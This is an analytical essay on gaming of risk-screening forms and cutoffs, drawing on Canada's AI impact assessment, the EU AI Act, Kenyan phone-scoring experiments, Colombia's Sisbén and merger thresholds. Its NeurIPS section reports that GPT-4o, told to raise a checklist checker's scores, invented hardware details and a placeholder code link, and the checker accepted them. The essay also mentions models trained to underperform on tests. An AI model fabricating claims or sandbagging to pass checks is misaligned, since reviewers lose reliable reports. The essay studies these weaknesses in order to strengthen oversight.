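Officials often have to fill in the form before they know everything about the system, because the Secretariat wants the first assessment at the start of the design phase. If they don't know an answer, they are instructed to "select the lowest score option". This is cautious for mitigation questions, since the department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but it can understate the risk on risk questions, where the lowest score means the least risk.

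If the team behind the project with 99 raw points doesn't yet know the answers that account for 15 of them, it scores 84, or 49.7%, by following the instruction, and lands in Level II without any mitigation points. The team did what the Secretariat told it to do, so it has not gamed anything. In Australia, by contrast, officers who are unsure must choose the higher rating. Canada's rule gives a team that suspects a problem with its data another reason to fill in the form before investigating the problem.

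Departments must complete the assessment again before launch, to confirm that the results match the system they built. By then the team should know more, and its answers should replace the low defaults, but the same instruction still applies, so anything the team hasn't found out continues to count as low risk. A simple fix would be to score unknown risk answers at the maximum until someone supplies the facts. This would place some harmless projects at a higher level at first, but it would reward the team for finding out.

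The Government of Canada's online *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* makes it easy to see how a project is scoring. In version 0.10.0, the start page has a panel showing the impact level, current score, raw score and mitigation score, all at their lowest values before the user answers any questions. The page invites departments to use the tool "as many times as you need" during design and implementation. Answers stay in the user's browser unless the user saves them to a file, and the government does not collect them.

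An honest team can use this to compare designs, for example by checking whether a version without personal data would have a lower level, but a team that only wants the lower level can change its answers without changing the design. Departments publish only the final results, so a reader can't tell whether a team completed the assessment once or adjusted it ten times. If the tool kept earlier versions for the peer reviewer, the reviewer could ask why an answer had changed, and teams could still experiment freely.

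### The government's case for an open form

The points for each answer are also public. The Government of Canada explains in its instructions for programmers that each answer's label ends with its weight. In the sample question, "Yes" carries three points and "No" carries none. Anyone who can open the question file can work out which answers give the lowest score.

The government chose to develop the form in public, and it lets other countries and organisations reuse the code and suggest improvements. In *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the Government of Canada's chief information officer presents the directive as a way to reinforce transparency and accountability and to protect people from harm. Departments must also publish their final assessments, which lets outsiders who know the programme see their answers.

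A contributor on GitHub, which hosts the tool's code, reported that people struggled with the percentage cutoffs because the tool displays points. The contributor proposed adding the cutoffs in points, which at the time were 0 to 31 for Level I and 32 to 63 for Level II, out of a maximum of 126. This would save honest officials some arithmetic, but dishonest ones could also use it to see exactly how many points they needed to lose. Anyone able to game the form could already have calculated that from the percentages.

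Publication has produced some useful scrutiny. Kaye (2024), in *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*, interviewed an immigration lawyer, William Tao, and two officials who oversee the form. Tao's main public source on the automated systems affecting his clients was the immigration department's assessments. When the department published a supporting analysis of one tool's effects by gender and age, Tao and his colleagues learned that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affected how the tool categorised applicants. They had asked for such analyses before, with little success.

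By August 2024, departments had published 22 assessments, nearly half of them about systems at the immigration department. Benoit Deshaies, one of the officials, acknowledged that the assessments varied in quality. Departments don't have to work with his team, and in the early years they often had their IT staff fill in the form, who might know little about law or human rights. Poor answers from such staff are more likely to be mistakes than gaming. But publishing an assessment offers little protection against mistakes or gaming if nobody with the relevant knowledge reads it.

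The draft revision of the directive would tighten the definition of a system in production, so that a department could not avoid the form by calling a live system a pilot. The definition excludes systems used solely for research and experimentation or in test environments, but it covers any system whose outputs affect real clients, even during beta or user testing. The draft also has departments send the Secretariat a summary before launch of how the system meets the directive, so that the central agency hears about the project from the department itself.

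### How little a published assessment explains

Published answers are most useful when they contain enough detail for an outsider to dispute them. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examines this for a system that Canada's immigration department uses on temporary visa applications from abroad. The system groups applications by complexity and automatically finds some applicants eligible. It doesn't refuse anyone, and officers make the final decision on every application.

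Only nine of the 65 risk questions ask for a long written explanation. Most of the others offer fixed choices, often just yes or no. The department rated the system Level II overall and its effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact". Its stated reasons were that the system only triages, automates only positive findings, and follows immigration law. The assessment gives little detail about which features the system uses or how the sorting affects an application afterwards. It mentions bias tests and other records, but repeatedly notes that many are not public.

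Fixed choices limit slanted wording, since a department can't surround a "yes" with reassuring prose, and they let readers compare answers across projects. But they still require judgement, because "little to no impact" is an estimate even when an official picks it from a list. Short answers also give critics little to check. Das and colleagues conclude that outsiders can't verify many of the department's claims about fairness and safeguards.

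They compared the assessment with 3,227 posts from Reddit forums on Canadian immigration, although only about 5% of the posts fell into groups specifically about these visas. Posters described long waits and refusals that had disrupted job offers, family visits and plans for a birth. They also traded guesses about how much money an applicant needs in the bank. The posts suggest that a visa decision can have serious consequences, but they are weak evidence against the department's rating, because people who post about their applications aren't a representative sample and couldn't know whether the triage system had slowed their own case. The department may have been right that the software adds little to the harm visa decisions already do, but the form didn't require it to make that argument at length.

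The National Research Council, a federal research agency, peer-reviewed the system and praised its use of a decision tree, a type of model that people can read as a series of rules. The review mainly examined the modelling method and added little evidence on whether "little to no impact" was justified. The government's 2025 update to the form added more detailed questions and more space for explaining impacts and safeguards.

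### The EU's self-exemption

The EU's AI Act relies on a legal test that the provider, usually the company that develops the system, applies to its own product. An annex to the Act lists uses that normally count as high-risk, in areas such as hiring, education, credit and policing. Providers of high-risk systems have duties that include risk management, documentation and human oversight. Article 6(3) lets a provider conclude that its system isn't high-risk even though the use is on the list. The system must not pose a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and must meet at least one of four conditions:

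- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories.
- It improves the result of a finished human activity, for example by polishing the language of a completed draft.
- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, and isn't meant to replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review. A tool that checks whether a teacher's marks are out of line with that teacher's usual pattern may qualify.
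- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment, such as translating the documents in a file.

However, a system on the list always counts as high-risk if it profiles people, meaning it automatically processes personal data to evaluate matters such as their work performance, health, reliability or behaviour. So a provider of software that scores job applicants can't exempt it by describing the score as preparation for an interview.

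The profiling exception is the easiest part of the test to verify, because an inspector can examine the system's data and output. Whether a task is "narrow" or "preparatory" depends more on how the provider describes it. For example, a provider might describe software that summarises asylum interviews as preparatory, because an official reads the summary and then decides. If officials have no time to read the full transcript, a sentence missing from the summary could decide the case. The provider's description would be accurate on paper, but whether the exemption was justified would depend on how officials worked, which the provider might not know.

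Nobody has to approve the provider's conclusion before the system goes on the market. The provider must document its reasoning, give the document to national authorities on request, and register itself and the system in an EU database. An authority that suspects a wrong classification can evaluate the system and order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules. The Act provides for fines if the provider misclassified the system to circumvent those rules. This separates deceit from honest error, but an authority seeking such a fine has to show both that the classification was wrong and why the provider chose it.

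### How registration nearly disappeared

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to drop the registration duty for systems that providers had themselves exempted. Providers would still have had to document their reasoning and produce it on request. The change would have saved them some paperwork on systems they considered harmless. But an authority can only request a document if it knows the system exists, and without registration it would have had to learn that from complaints, accidents or its own market research.

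The European Parliament and the Council restored the duty in Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The amended Act also postpones the high-risk rules. For the uses in the annex, they now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and for AI built into regulated products such as machinery, they start on 2 August 2028. Providers have therefore not yet needed to rely on the exemption, so nobody can count how many use it wrongly.

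A register lets inspectors choose entries to check at random. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, a provider's entry must name the condition the provider relies on and summarise the grounds, so inspectors could also check more of the entries that cite a particular condition if it attracted doubtful claims. Entries for law enforcement, migration and border control go into a section that the public can't see.

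The register has a gap like the one in Australia's scope check, because it covers only systems whose use is on the list and whose provider claims an exemption. A provider has nothing to register if it describes its product as having a use that isn't on the list. For example, a company could sell software for "workplace analytics" without mentioning promotions, although its customers use it to choose whom to promote. Inspectors would have to find such products through advertisements, customer contracts or complaints.

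The Act also requires the Commission to issue guidelines with practical examples of systems that are and aren't high-risk. The examples should reduce honest mistakes, especially by small firms without specialist lawyers. They also give other firms a description to copy, so they are more useful if they explain which facts about a system determine its classification.

### Lawful ways around the Act

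In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) searched the whole AI Act for similar weaknesses. They study "avoision", a legal term for conduct between avoidance and evasion. They included a strategy only if it complied with the letter of the Act, ran against its purpose, and made economic sense for the firm. This excludes false answers and secret deployments. Their taxonomy sorts the strategies into three tiers by how much of the Act the firm escapes.

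| Tier | What the firm gains | Possible strategy | Precedent from another field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The Act doesn't apply | Put a person or simple rule-based software between the AI and its users | After the EU regulated genetically modified crops, seed producers altered plants with radiation and chemicals instead |
| Exemptions | All or some duties fall away | Structure commercial work as scientific research | Japan killed about 330 whales a year under an exemption for research |
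| Categories | Lighter duties apply | Present a tool for schools as a general-purpose model | Chrysler designed a 2001 vehicle to count as a light truck rather than a passenger car |

The financial motive is plausible. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that compliance could cost up to €400,000 for some systems and add as much as 17% to development costs. The Act's fines for the most serious violations reach €35 million or 7% of global revenue. Such fines discourage open violations, but a firm that stays within the letter of the law faces none. The expected penalty in the earlier inequality is then zero, and the firm gains whenever the lawful workaround costs less than compliance.

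In the scope tier, the main strategy is a "human veneer", which presents a person as the decision-maker. The Act defines an AI system as machine-based and as operating with some degree of autonomy, so a firm might argue that software which only advises a person has no autonomy and isn't covered. The risk may hardly change, because people tend to rely too much on such advice. The legal argument looks weak, however, because Article 6(3) offers an exemption to tools that do preparatory work for a human assessment, and they wouldn't need one if advisory software were outside the Act altogether. A firm might also run the AI outside the EU and have a person there pass on a decision based on its output. The drafters partly anticipated this in an introductory recital that extends the Act to foreign systems whose output is intended for use in the Union.

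The research exemption covers systems that a firm develops solely for scientific research and development. But the same team may do research and build products, and datasets collected for research sometimes end up in commercial use. A firm could classify early work as research while knowing that some of it will probably go into a product. Conditions like those Australia sets for experiments would limit this relabelling.

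The category tier includes ways to shift duties to someone else. The Act places most duties on the provider, but a customer who changes a system's intended purpose can become the provider. This gives the original developer a reason to define the purpose narrowly and avoid anticipating other uses. For general-purpose models, firms may also choose favorable tests or stay below the Act's training-compute threshold. One tactic on the list, training a model to underperform on tests, fits the definition poorly because the closest precedent that Yew and colleagues cite, Volkswagen's software for cheating emissions tests, was unlawful.

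They acknowledge that there is "little documentation of avoision in the wild" under the Act, since the law is new and firms are still working out their response. Most of their evidence therefore comes from other industries. It shows that companies and governments have exploited definitions when they benefited from it, but not which of the AI strategies firms will use, and courts may rule some of them out. The few current observations about AI are suggestive at best. Workday, which sells recruitment software, has promoted AI rules that would apply only when AI is a "controlling" factor in a consequential decision. Under such a rule, a company could argue that software which merely combines several signals isn't covered. But this is lobbying about a future rule, so it doesn't show how Workday behaves under an existing one.

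For the scope tier, Yew and colleagues want lawmakers to state that adding a person or conventional software doesn't take a system outside the Act. For the exemptions, they propose technical standards that specify what a firm must release to call a model open source. For the categories, they suggest that the EU consider requiring independent third-party risk assessments, because much of the firms' freedom to choose a category comes from assessing their own systems. They also accept that some loopholes lead to useful innovation, which could be lost if every loophole were closed.

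## What experiments show when people or models learn the rule

An organisation that publishes its screening criteria needs to know how much accuracy it will lose once submitters tailor their answers to them. Theory predicts a loss but not its size. A field experiment in Kenya measured the loss for a rule that paid people according to how they used their phones. Experiments closer to the intake-form case have tested whether AI checkers notice claims that the underlying document doesn't support.

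### Paying people to look rich to an app

In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 measures of phone use. The app imitated digital credit products, which use phone data to decide who gets a small loan. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from lending, so they paid participants each week based on what the app predicted about them. One message offered up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings (about $10) if the app predicted that the user was a high earner. Others offered rewards if it predicted that the user was intelligent or skilled with technology.

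The app made each guess with a formula that used at most three behaviours, such as a fixed sum plus an amount for each call and minus an amount for each text. The researchers chose at random who saw the formula. Participants who didn't see it learned only what the app was meant to guess and how much they could earn. The others also saw the rate for each behaviour and could use a calculator to see how their behaviour would affect their earnings, much as Canada's online form displays a running score.

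In earlier weeks, the researchers had measured how easily people could change each behaviour. They sometimes paid a flat amount, which showed how participants normally used their phones. At other times they paid for a single behaviour, such as 12 shillings for every incoming call up to a limit of 250. They chose the behaviour and rate at random, so they could attribute the average change to the payment.

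In the model, each further change takes more effort than the last, so changing a behaviour by d units costs a person ½cd². If the person is paid β cents per unit, they gain βd − ½cd², which is greatest when d = β/c. The lower c is, the more people change the behaviour for the same pay.

| Behaviour | Estimated cost (c) | Weekly change at 1 cent per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
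| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Number of people who text the user | 6.04 | 0.2 |
| Average call length (seconds) | 3.1 million | Almost none |

Texts were the easiest behaviour to fake. Calls took more effort, especially incoming ones, which depend on somebody else. But when the researchers paid for missed incoming calls, participants also sent more texts, possibly to ask friends to ring.

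These estimates describe what people did, and somebody may later find an easier way to fake the same behavior. A respondent to a related survey pointed out that two friends could raise their average call length, which looks almost impossible to change, by leaving a line open all day. The survey, in the August 2026 online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026), asked 171 people, including 13 experts, how Kenyans would respond to the payments. Their answers implied that faking a text count was about 100 times as costly as it proved to be, and they saw little difference between texts and calls. In a simulation, a formula based on these guesses still achieved about four-fifths of the possible improvement for income, but it made no real difference for intelligence. A rough ranking of questions by how easy their answers are to fake may therefore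 be better than none.

### What disclosure did to accuracy

To account for how hard each behaviour is to change, the researchers predicted how each participant would behave under a candidate formula, then chose the formula whose payments would be most accurate after those changes. The fixed sum can offset gaming only if everyone responds equally. But in Kenya, a person at the 90th percentile of gaming ability could change behaviour twice as easily as one at the 10th. These differences most distort the behaviours that are easiest to change, so the robust formula generally gives them less weight.

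The standard income formula deducted 0.395 cents for each text sent, while the robust one deducted 0.107. Dividing these deductions by the cost of 0.035 implies that a typical participant who knew the formula would send about 11 fewer texts a week under the standard formula and three fewer under the robust one. Outgoing calls were harder to fake, and the payment for them fell only from 0.625 cents under the standard formula to 0.542 under the robust one.

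The table gives the typical error in the weekly payment (the root mean squared error) across all the characteristics that the app tried to guess.

| | Formula hidden | Formula disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rule | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust rule | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23%. When the robust rule was disclosed instead, the error was 9.3% higher than the hidden standard rule's. Both estimates are imprecise, with 95% ranges of roughly 11% to 34% and 1% to 17%. The robust rule was 11% less accurate when disclosed than when hidden. Its advantage over the standard rule under disclosure was statistically significant across all targets together, but not for income alone.

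The 2026 appendix gives the same four errors. Earlier versions of the paper report somewhat different losses. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) reports 23% and about 8%, and *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (July 2023) reports 17% and 6%. In every version, disclosure did less damage to the robust rule.

Hiding the formula worked well in this setting. Among participants who didn't know it, 61% of the estimated effects went in the unrewarded direction, while among those who knew it, 75% went in the rewarded direction. But the researchers designed the experiment to limit learning. They never gave participants a hidden formula for a characteristic if they had already seen a formula for that characteristic, and no such limit applies to teams that regularly file AI intake forms.

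Organisations often respond to gaming by refitting the rule to newer data. In simulations based on the Kenyan estimates, the refitted rule came close to the robust rule's accuracy after about four rounds, then got worse. When predicting intelligence, it eventually did worse than the original rule. Each refit assumes that people will keep behaving as they did under the previous formula, but the new formula gives them a reason to fake different behaviours.

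The experiment probably overstates the usual benefit of a robust rule, because Björkegren and colleagues favoured characteristics for which the standard and robust formulas differed noticeably. They acknowledge that such characteristics tend to be more sensitive to manipulation than a random selection. The phone data were also weak predictors, explaining only about 3% of the variation in income. And people gamed the standard rules less than the model predicted: the error under disclosure was $4.64, compared with a predicted $7.78.

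### A language model that rewrote a checklist

Changing the text on a form takes less effort than changing phone habits, especially if a language model does the writing. NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, requires authors to attach a checklist of 15 questions on topics such as data access, computing resources and ethics. Authors answer "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and justify each answer.

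Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues (2024), in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*, offered authors an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4. It compared each checklist answer with the text of the paper and either reported no significant concerns or asked for improvements. Authors volunteered 234 submissions, covering 184 distinct papers. Only the authors saw the results, so a better score didn't improve a paper's chance of acceptance.

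The researchers then simulated authors who wanted a better score without improving their papers. They gave the checklists to another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, and told it to rewrite the justifications in response to the assistant's feedback. It had three rounds, the same number of submissions that real authors could make, and kept its best attempt for each question. The researchers ran each of these attempts through the assistant three more times so that a single lucky score would not decide the result.

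Average scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions, although the papers hadn't changed. When the researchers read the new justifications, they found a description of hardware that appeared nowhere in the paper and a placeholder web address given as the link to the paper's code. The assistant had accepted both. Some of the other revisions may have been legitimate clarifications, so invention may not explain the whole increase.

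The assistant was strict with honest authors, asking for improvements on at least eight of the 15 questions in every submission. Of the 52 survey responses that described problems, 20 mentioned inaccuracy and 14 mentioned excessive strictness. A high rejection rate therefore doesn't show that a checker will catch false answers. An organisation needs to test its checker with answers it knows are false.

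Real authors also rewrote their justifications after feedback, changing at least one in 39 of the 40 cases where they submitted a paper twice. More than half of the changed justifications at least doubled in length. The assistant's verdict improved for 13% of the questions with a new justification, compared with 7% of those where authors changed neither the answer nor the justification. Since the scores were private, the longer text is not a sign of gaming. NeurIPS (2024) concluded that the assistant could help authors but "may be a poor substitute for human review".

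### Whether newer checkers still accept unsupported claims

The models in that experiment are now old, but at least one newer model has the same weakness. *Analysis of Results in the ML Research Field* (Opritoiu, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, tested a preview of Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash on 30 cases. Ten checklists claimed a link to code that didn't exist, ten falsely claimed that the paper described the computing resources, and ten correctly stated that the paper gave its experimental settings.

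The model had to quote evidence for its verdicts. It quoted the false checklist in eight of the ten cases about links and five of the ten about computing resources. In the ten truthful cases, it always quoted the paper itself. A warning in capital letters not to rely on the authors' answers didn't stop the model from using the checklist, but it made the model more critical. The final verdict was right in 24 of the 30 cases, so the model rejected at least 14 of the 20 false claims. Only removing the checklist from the file made the model rely entirely on the paper.

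The test was small, and its truthful cases concerned a different question from the false ones, so part of the contrast may reflect how easy each question was. Gemini 3.0 Flash also couldn't open links, so it couldn't verify code that was supposedly online. It was not among the strongest models available in late 2026, and those might do better.

A document can be complete and consistent even when the work it describes fails, so better reading wouldn't solve the whole problem. Opritoiu also gave the model 40 papers whose results other researchers had tried to reproduce. It predicted the outcome correctly for only 14 of them and often underestimated the risk of failure. A checker that compares an AI intake form with the team's own design document has a similar limit.

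### How far honest people differ

Completed forms can also differ when nobody has a reason to game them. In the classroom study described earlier, Johnson and Heidari gave each student team one of two imaginary products: a video chatbot whose users could choose its character, or a version that interviewed job applicants. Each team had up to 80 minutes with a form from Microsoft, the Canadian government or the US government's council of chief information officers.

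The form influenced what the students noticed. Five students listed stereotyping among their main concerns afterwards, and all five had used Microsoft's form. Several users of the American form, the only one with a question about people under 18, mentioned effects on children. Half of the students changed their minds about which value was most urgent. No comparison group discussed a product without a form, so some of these changes may have come from the discussion itself.

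The students had only a short description of each product, and some filled the gaps with assumptions about how people would use it. Others didn't know the legal terms. The chatbot with no fixed purpose was particularly difficult because its risks depended on where customers used it. One student struggled to choose a single role for humans when several were possible. Real teams that fill in a form at the design stage face many of the same uncertainties.

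The study shows why honest answers might differ but doesn't measure how often two teams would rate the same product differently. Its 38 students made up only about two teams for each combination of product and form, which is too few to estimate that rate.

In the NeurIPS experiment, when authors resubmitted a paper without changing an answer or its justification, the AI checker's verdict on that question still changed 19% of the time. This is only a rough measure of the checker's inconsistency, because edits to the paper may explain some of the changes.

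An organisation can measure disagreement on its own screen by asking two people to rate the same systems independently. Suppose two honest officers rate 100 systems as follows:

| | Officer B rates low | Officer B rates higher |
|---|---|---|
| **Officer A rates low** | 70 | 10 |
| **Officer A rates higher** | 10 | 10 |

The two officers agree on 80 of the 100 systems. But each rates 80% of systems as low, so they would agree on about 68 even if they assigned those ratings at random. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this by dividing the improvement over chance by the largest possible improvement, which gives (80 − 68)/(100 − 68) = 0.375.

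Teams could exploit this disagreement without giving a false answer. Either officer alone would send 20 systems to full review, but if every team chose the officer who was more lenient about its system, only 10 would go. Under Australia's rule that officers who disagree must choose the higher rating, 30 would go. Disagreement also makes gaming harder to prove, because a reviewer who disputes a low rating may have judged the same facts differently.

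### What carries over to a safety screen

The Kenyan participants had to change their behaviour to earn more. A team submitting an AI system faces a similar effort only if it has to change the system or how people use it. Where it does, an organisation could estimate how much work each fact takes to change and give less weight to the easy ones. The results for incoming calls suggest that facts involving other people, such as contracts with customers, may be harder to manipulate than facts a team controls alone.

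The method helps less with written statements because c is close to zero for them, so a robust rule would give them almost no weight. This is consistent with the proof by Estornell and colleagues about unaudited reports.

The 23% loss in Kenya can't be converted into a number of missed cases either. Participants' pay generally rose gradually with each rewarded action, whereas a screening questionnaire has a cutoff. A small change in the answers can exempt a system just above the cutoff from review but makes no difference to one far above it. The rewards were also small, averaging about $4 a week under the disclosed standard rules, while an exemption may save a product team months of delay.

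The NeurIPS attack used a simulated submitter, a program instructed to raise a score. Unlike a human submitter, it had no reputation to lose if a colleague read the form. The experiment therefore shows what the checker would accept, but not how many people would try to deceive it. It also shows that deception might take little work, since the model needed only the checker's feedback to produce convincing text. The same concern applies to prefilled forms such as Meta's if nobody compares the text with the actual system.

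A company could test its own screen more directly by showing the scoring rules to a random half of its teams. Independent reviewers who had not seen the forms would then rate the risk of every system as built. Some forms in both groups would understate the risk because of honest disagreement or ordinary gaming. Any additional understatement among the teams shown the rules would be the effect of disclosure. Teams that used the rules to make their systems safer would not add to the understatement, because the reviewers' risk ratings would fall along with the scores on the forms.

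## What large datasets show about behaviour at cutoffs and on exempt routes

When a government has scored millions of households or logged thousands of company mergers against a fixed cutoff, researchers can sometimes use the totals instead of an experiment to look for signs of gaming, even if no single record looks suspicious. AI screens haven't produced data on this scale, so the best evidence comes from welfare benefits, mergers and medical devices.

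### How bunching reveals gaming

Scores that depend on many separate facts usually form a smooth curve. If 520 systems score between 36 and 40, about as many should score between 41 and 45, because nothing about the systems themselves changes at 40. But if 40 is the cutoff for the light route and submitters shade their answers, forms bunch in the band just below it and the band just above it empties. An invented screen with 10,000 forms might look like this:

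| Score | Forms expected from a smooth curve | Forms observed |
|---|---|---|
| 31 to 35 | 500 | 505 |
| 36 to 40 (light route) | 520 | 760 |
| 41 to 45 (full review) | 540 | 300 |
| 46 to 50 | 560 | 555 |

There are 240 more forms than expected just below the cutoff and 240 fewer than expected just above it. The simplest explanation is that about 240 submitters lowered their scores by a few points.

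The method needs a large number of forms. An organisation with 40 forms that expects four in the band below its cutoff would find seven or more about 10% of the time by chance. Looking for bunching also misses submitters who go well below the cutoff and systems that nobody submitted.

A pile-up can have innocent causes, and each calls for its own check:

| Innocent cause | Check |
|---|---|
| The scoring formula produces some totals more often than others | Simulate the possible combinations of answers |
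| People favour round numbers | See whether the pile-up moves when the cutoff moves |
| Conditions changed, so more cases truly fall below the cutoff | Measure similar cases in a survey with nothing at stake |
| The organisation began assessing different cases | Compare the mix of cases before and after |
| Submitters made real changes in order to qualify | Inspect cases just below the cutoff |

Round numbers are a serious problem in data on US mergers. Firms must notify the antitrust authorities before completing mergers above a certain value, which was $50 million for several years. In an online appendix on merger notification (2018), Wollmann counted 293 deals at exactly $50 million, but no more than ten in any of four nearby bands, each $100,000 wide. Wollmann therefore decided against a test that relied on a break at that value.

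In *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, Kepler, Naiker and Stewart (2021) examined US deals from 2001 to 2019 and found unusually many just below the notification threshold. The threshold changes every year and the cluster of deals moved with it, so a preference for round numbers can't explain the pattern. There was no cluster at the following year's threshold, or in the hotel and property industries, where deals never require notification.

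### Colombia's poverty score

Sisbén is a household questionnaire that Colombia introduced in the 1990s to decide who could receive social benefits. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2011) traces how local politicians learned to exploit it. The 2010 working version covers about 18 million urban records from 1994 to 2003.

Interviewers asked families about their schooling, income, housing and utilities. A computer program turned the answers to about 24 questions into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. For example, a cement floor added 3.7 points and a dirt floor added none. Urban families scoring 47 or less qualified for subsidised health insurance and, later, for a wider range of benefits.

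The central government wrote the questionnaire and the program, but municipalities conducted the interviews and processed the answers. Local politicians could therefore influence the data, and they had votes to gain from it. Mayors couldn't serve consecutive terms, but they could help their party or run for another office.

At first, many people believed that an interview was enough to get benefits, and municipalities held more interviews around elections, which Camacho and Conover call strategic but not necessarily corrupt. Some time after July 1997, the national planning department explained the scoring algorithm to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. Before 1998, the difference between the two sides of the cutoff score of 47 was too erratic to distinguish from zero. A sharp break appeared there in 1998 and grew until 2003.

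The timing suggests that officials used the algorithm to choose answers. However, at about the time officials got the algorithm, the public was also learning that a family needed a low score and not just an interview, which gave officials a stronger motive to choose answers that lowered scores. The data therefore can't show how much of the break resulted from disclosure alone.

The answers themselves provide further evidence of gaming. Camacho and Conover looked for families whose scores on all four parts of the questionnaire matched those of another family in the same municipality and month. They flagged the places and months with the highest share of matches, which gave them about 415,000 people with suspiciously similar answers. Of these, 97% scored under 47, compared with about half of the respondents in a national survey from 1993. Interviewers recorded 91% of them after 1997.

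In the most extreme case, one municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day, and all of them scored 31. Their records showed the same answers about schooling, earnings and possessions, and the same supervisor, coordinator and data entry person. Poor neighbours may honestly give similar answers, but that can't explain these records.

Camacho and Conover also recalculated each score from the recorded answers. Most matched the recorded scores, and the recalculated scores showed the same break at 47. Most of the manipulation was therefore in the answers, and a check of the arithmetic would not have caught it. However, four municipalities had whole-number scores that the formula couldn't produce, and eight accounted for most of the scores of exactly zero, which were very unlikely to be genuine.

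The records don't always show who changed the answers. Families reportedly hid possessions or borrowed children for the interview. Camacho and Conover thought manipulation during or after data entry was more likely, because staff would have noticed thousands of identical households if the answers had been changed earlier.

They then worked through the innocent explanations:

- The formula allows about 16 billion combinations of answers. The number of combinations that produce each score rises and falls smoothly, with no jump at 47.
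- Colombia had a recession in 1999, which could have pushed more families below the cutoff. But household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, whose answers didn't determine benefits, show no break. If many families had really given up possessions to qualify, the later surveys should have shown that too.
- Municipalities might have moved on to poorer areas. The number of interviews in poorer and richer neighbourhoods stayed fairly steady, however, and the municipalities conducting interviews didn't become poorer on average.

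A shift towards poorer families would move the whole curve to the left rather than create a sudden drop exactly at the cutoff. Camacho and Conover roughly estimate that three million people had their scores changed, equal to about a third of the number who should have qualified.

The break was larger where the previous mayoral election had been close. When competition was one standard deviation higher, the break in the six months before the next election was about 0.18 standard deviations larger. The link did not appear in interviews from the six months before that, or from the same months a year earlier, which supports the theory that politicians were seeking votes.

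Municipalities with more outside monitoring had slightly less manipulation. In Camacho and Conover's web appendix, the break at the cutoff was 0.03 to 0.07 standard deviations smaller in municipalities with one standard deviation more newspaper circulation or community organisations. These figures compare different municipalities, so some other advantage of the better-monitored ones could explain the difference. They only weakly support relying on publicity alone to keep answers honest.

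### How later versions of Sisbén responded

The second version of Sisbén began in 2003 with a new questionnaire and a secret algorithm. The government also restricted interviews before elections in some municipalities. Camacho and Conover note that later research found individuals gaming the second version too.

A policy paper from the Universidad de los Andes in Bogotá describes continual renewal of the index as the most important defence, because it keeps people from learning how to distort the score. However, repeated refitting eventually backfired in the Kenyan simulations, so renewal may work better if it adds new questions as well as reweighting the old ones.

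By the third version of Sisbén, the scores were again moving away from other measures of poverty. *Experimenting with Poverty* (Lopez, 2020), a critical study for the Colombian digital rights group Fundación Karisma, reports that, according to the planning department, poverty fell in sample surveys after 2011 but the share of people with low Sisbén scores rose. The department blamed the lack of a measure of earning capacity and of a system for verifying answers. A growing gap of this kind can therefore reveal a problem with a screen without showing whether gaming caused it.

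The government approved a fourth version in 2016 and promised in a press release, *Aprobada reforma al Sisbén para hacer justicia social* (2016), to punish "los tramposos" (the cheats). According to slides from the planning department, DNP (2020), interviewers replaced paper forms with mobile devices, and municipalities could send changes to a central database daily instead of sending a complete file monthly. Respondents had to answer under oath, and the department planned to check their answers against at least 34 other databases.

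The department kept the algorithm secret and told Fundación Karisma, which had asked for details, that disclosure might lead people to falsify their information. Lopez objects that people can't understand or contest a score without knowing how the state calculates it. Lopez also says some people have refused interviews for fear of losing benefits.

In 2026, El Cronista's *Cambia el Sisbén para siempre* reported that Sisbén had begun comparing answers with health, employment and tax records in real time. An earlier comparison with health and pension records had flagged 653,000 Sisbén records of people who appeared to have high incomes or to have died. That figure is not a count of cheats, since families may fail to report a death and official databases contain mistakes. It also doesn't show whether manipulation had become more or less common.

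### Who uses an exemption

An exemption can also change which projects people start. Wollmann (2019), in *Stealth Consolidation*, studied this after the United States raised its merger notification threshold from $15 million to $50 million in February 2001. Mergers between the two values became exempt from notification, although they remained illegal if they substantially harmed competition. Yearly averages in Wollmann's appendix show how little the authorities then saw of them:

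| | 1994–2000 | 2002–2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Notifications of newly exempt mergers | 1,732 | 5 |
| Investigations of newly exempt mergers (partly estimated) | 160 | 12 |
| Investigations of mergers that still required notice | 286 | 250 |

To find out how firms reacted, Wollmann combined three comparisons: years before and after the change, newly exempt mergers and ones that always required notice, and mergers between competitors and other mergers. General economic trends should affect all these groups, but merging competitors gain the most from avoiding antitrust review.

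The newly exempt group gained about 324 more mergers between competitors a year than the comparisons would predict. This increase is relative to the comparisons, and the total number of newly exempt mergers fell after the boom of the late 1990s. When Wollmann excluded the largest deals or the software industry, the estimate fell to around 240 but was still clear.

This fits the prediction of adverse selection, but it isn't evidence of gaming, because Congress moved the cutoff and firms could use the new exemption without misdescribing anything. The deals that Kepler and colleagues found bunched just below the threshold come closer to gaming. They typically had lower purchase premiums and more often promised later payments or jobs for the target's managers, which can keep the declared price down. They were also more likely to involve direct competitors. The law forbids firms to manipulate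 a deal's value to avoid notification, so some of these arrangements may have been illegal, but we can't identify which ones from the bunching alone.

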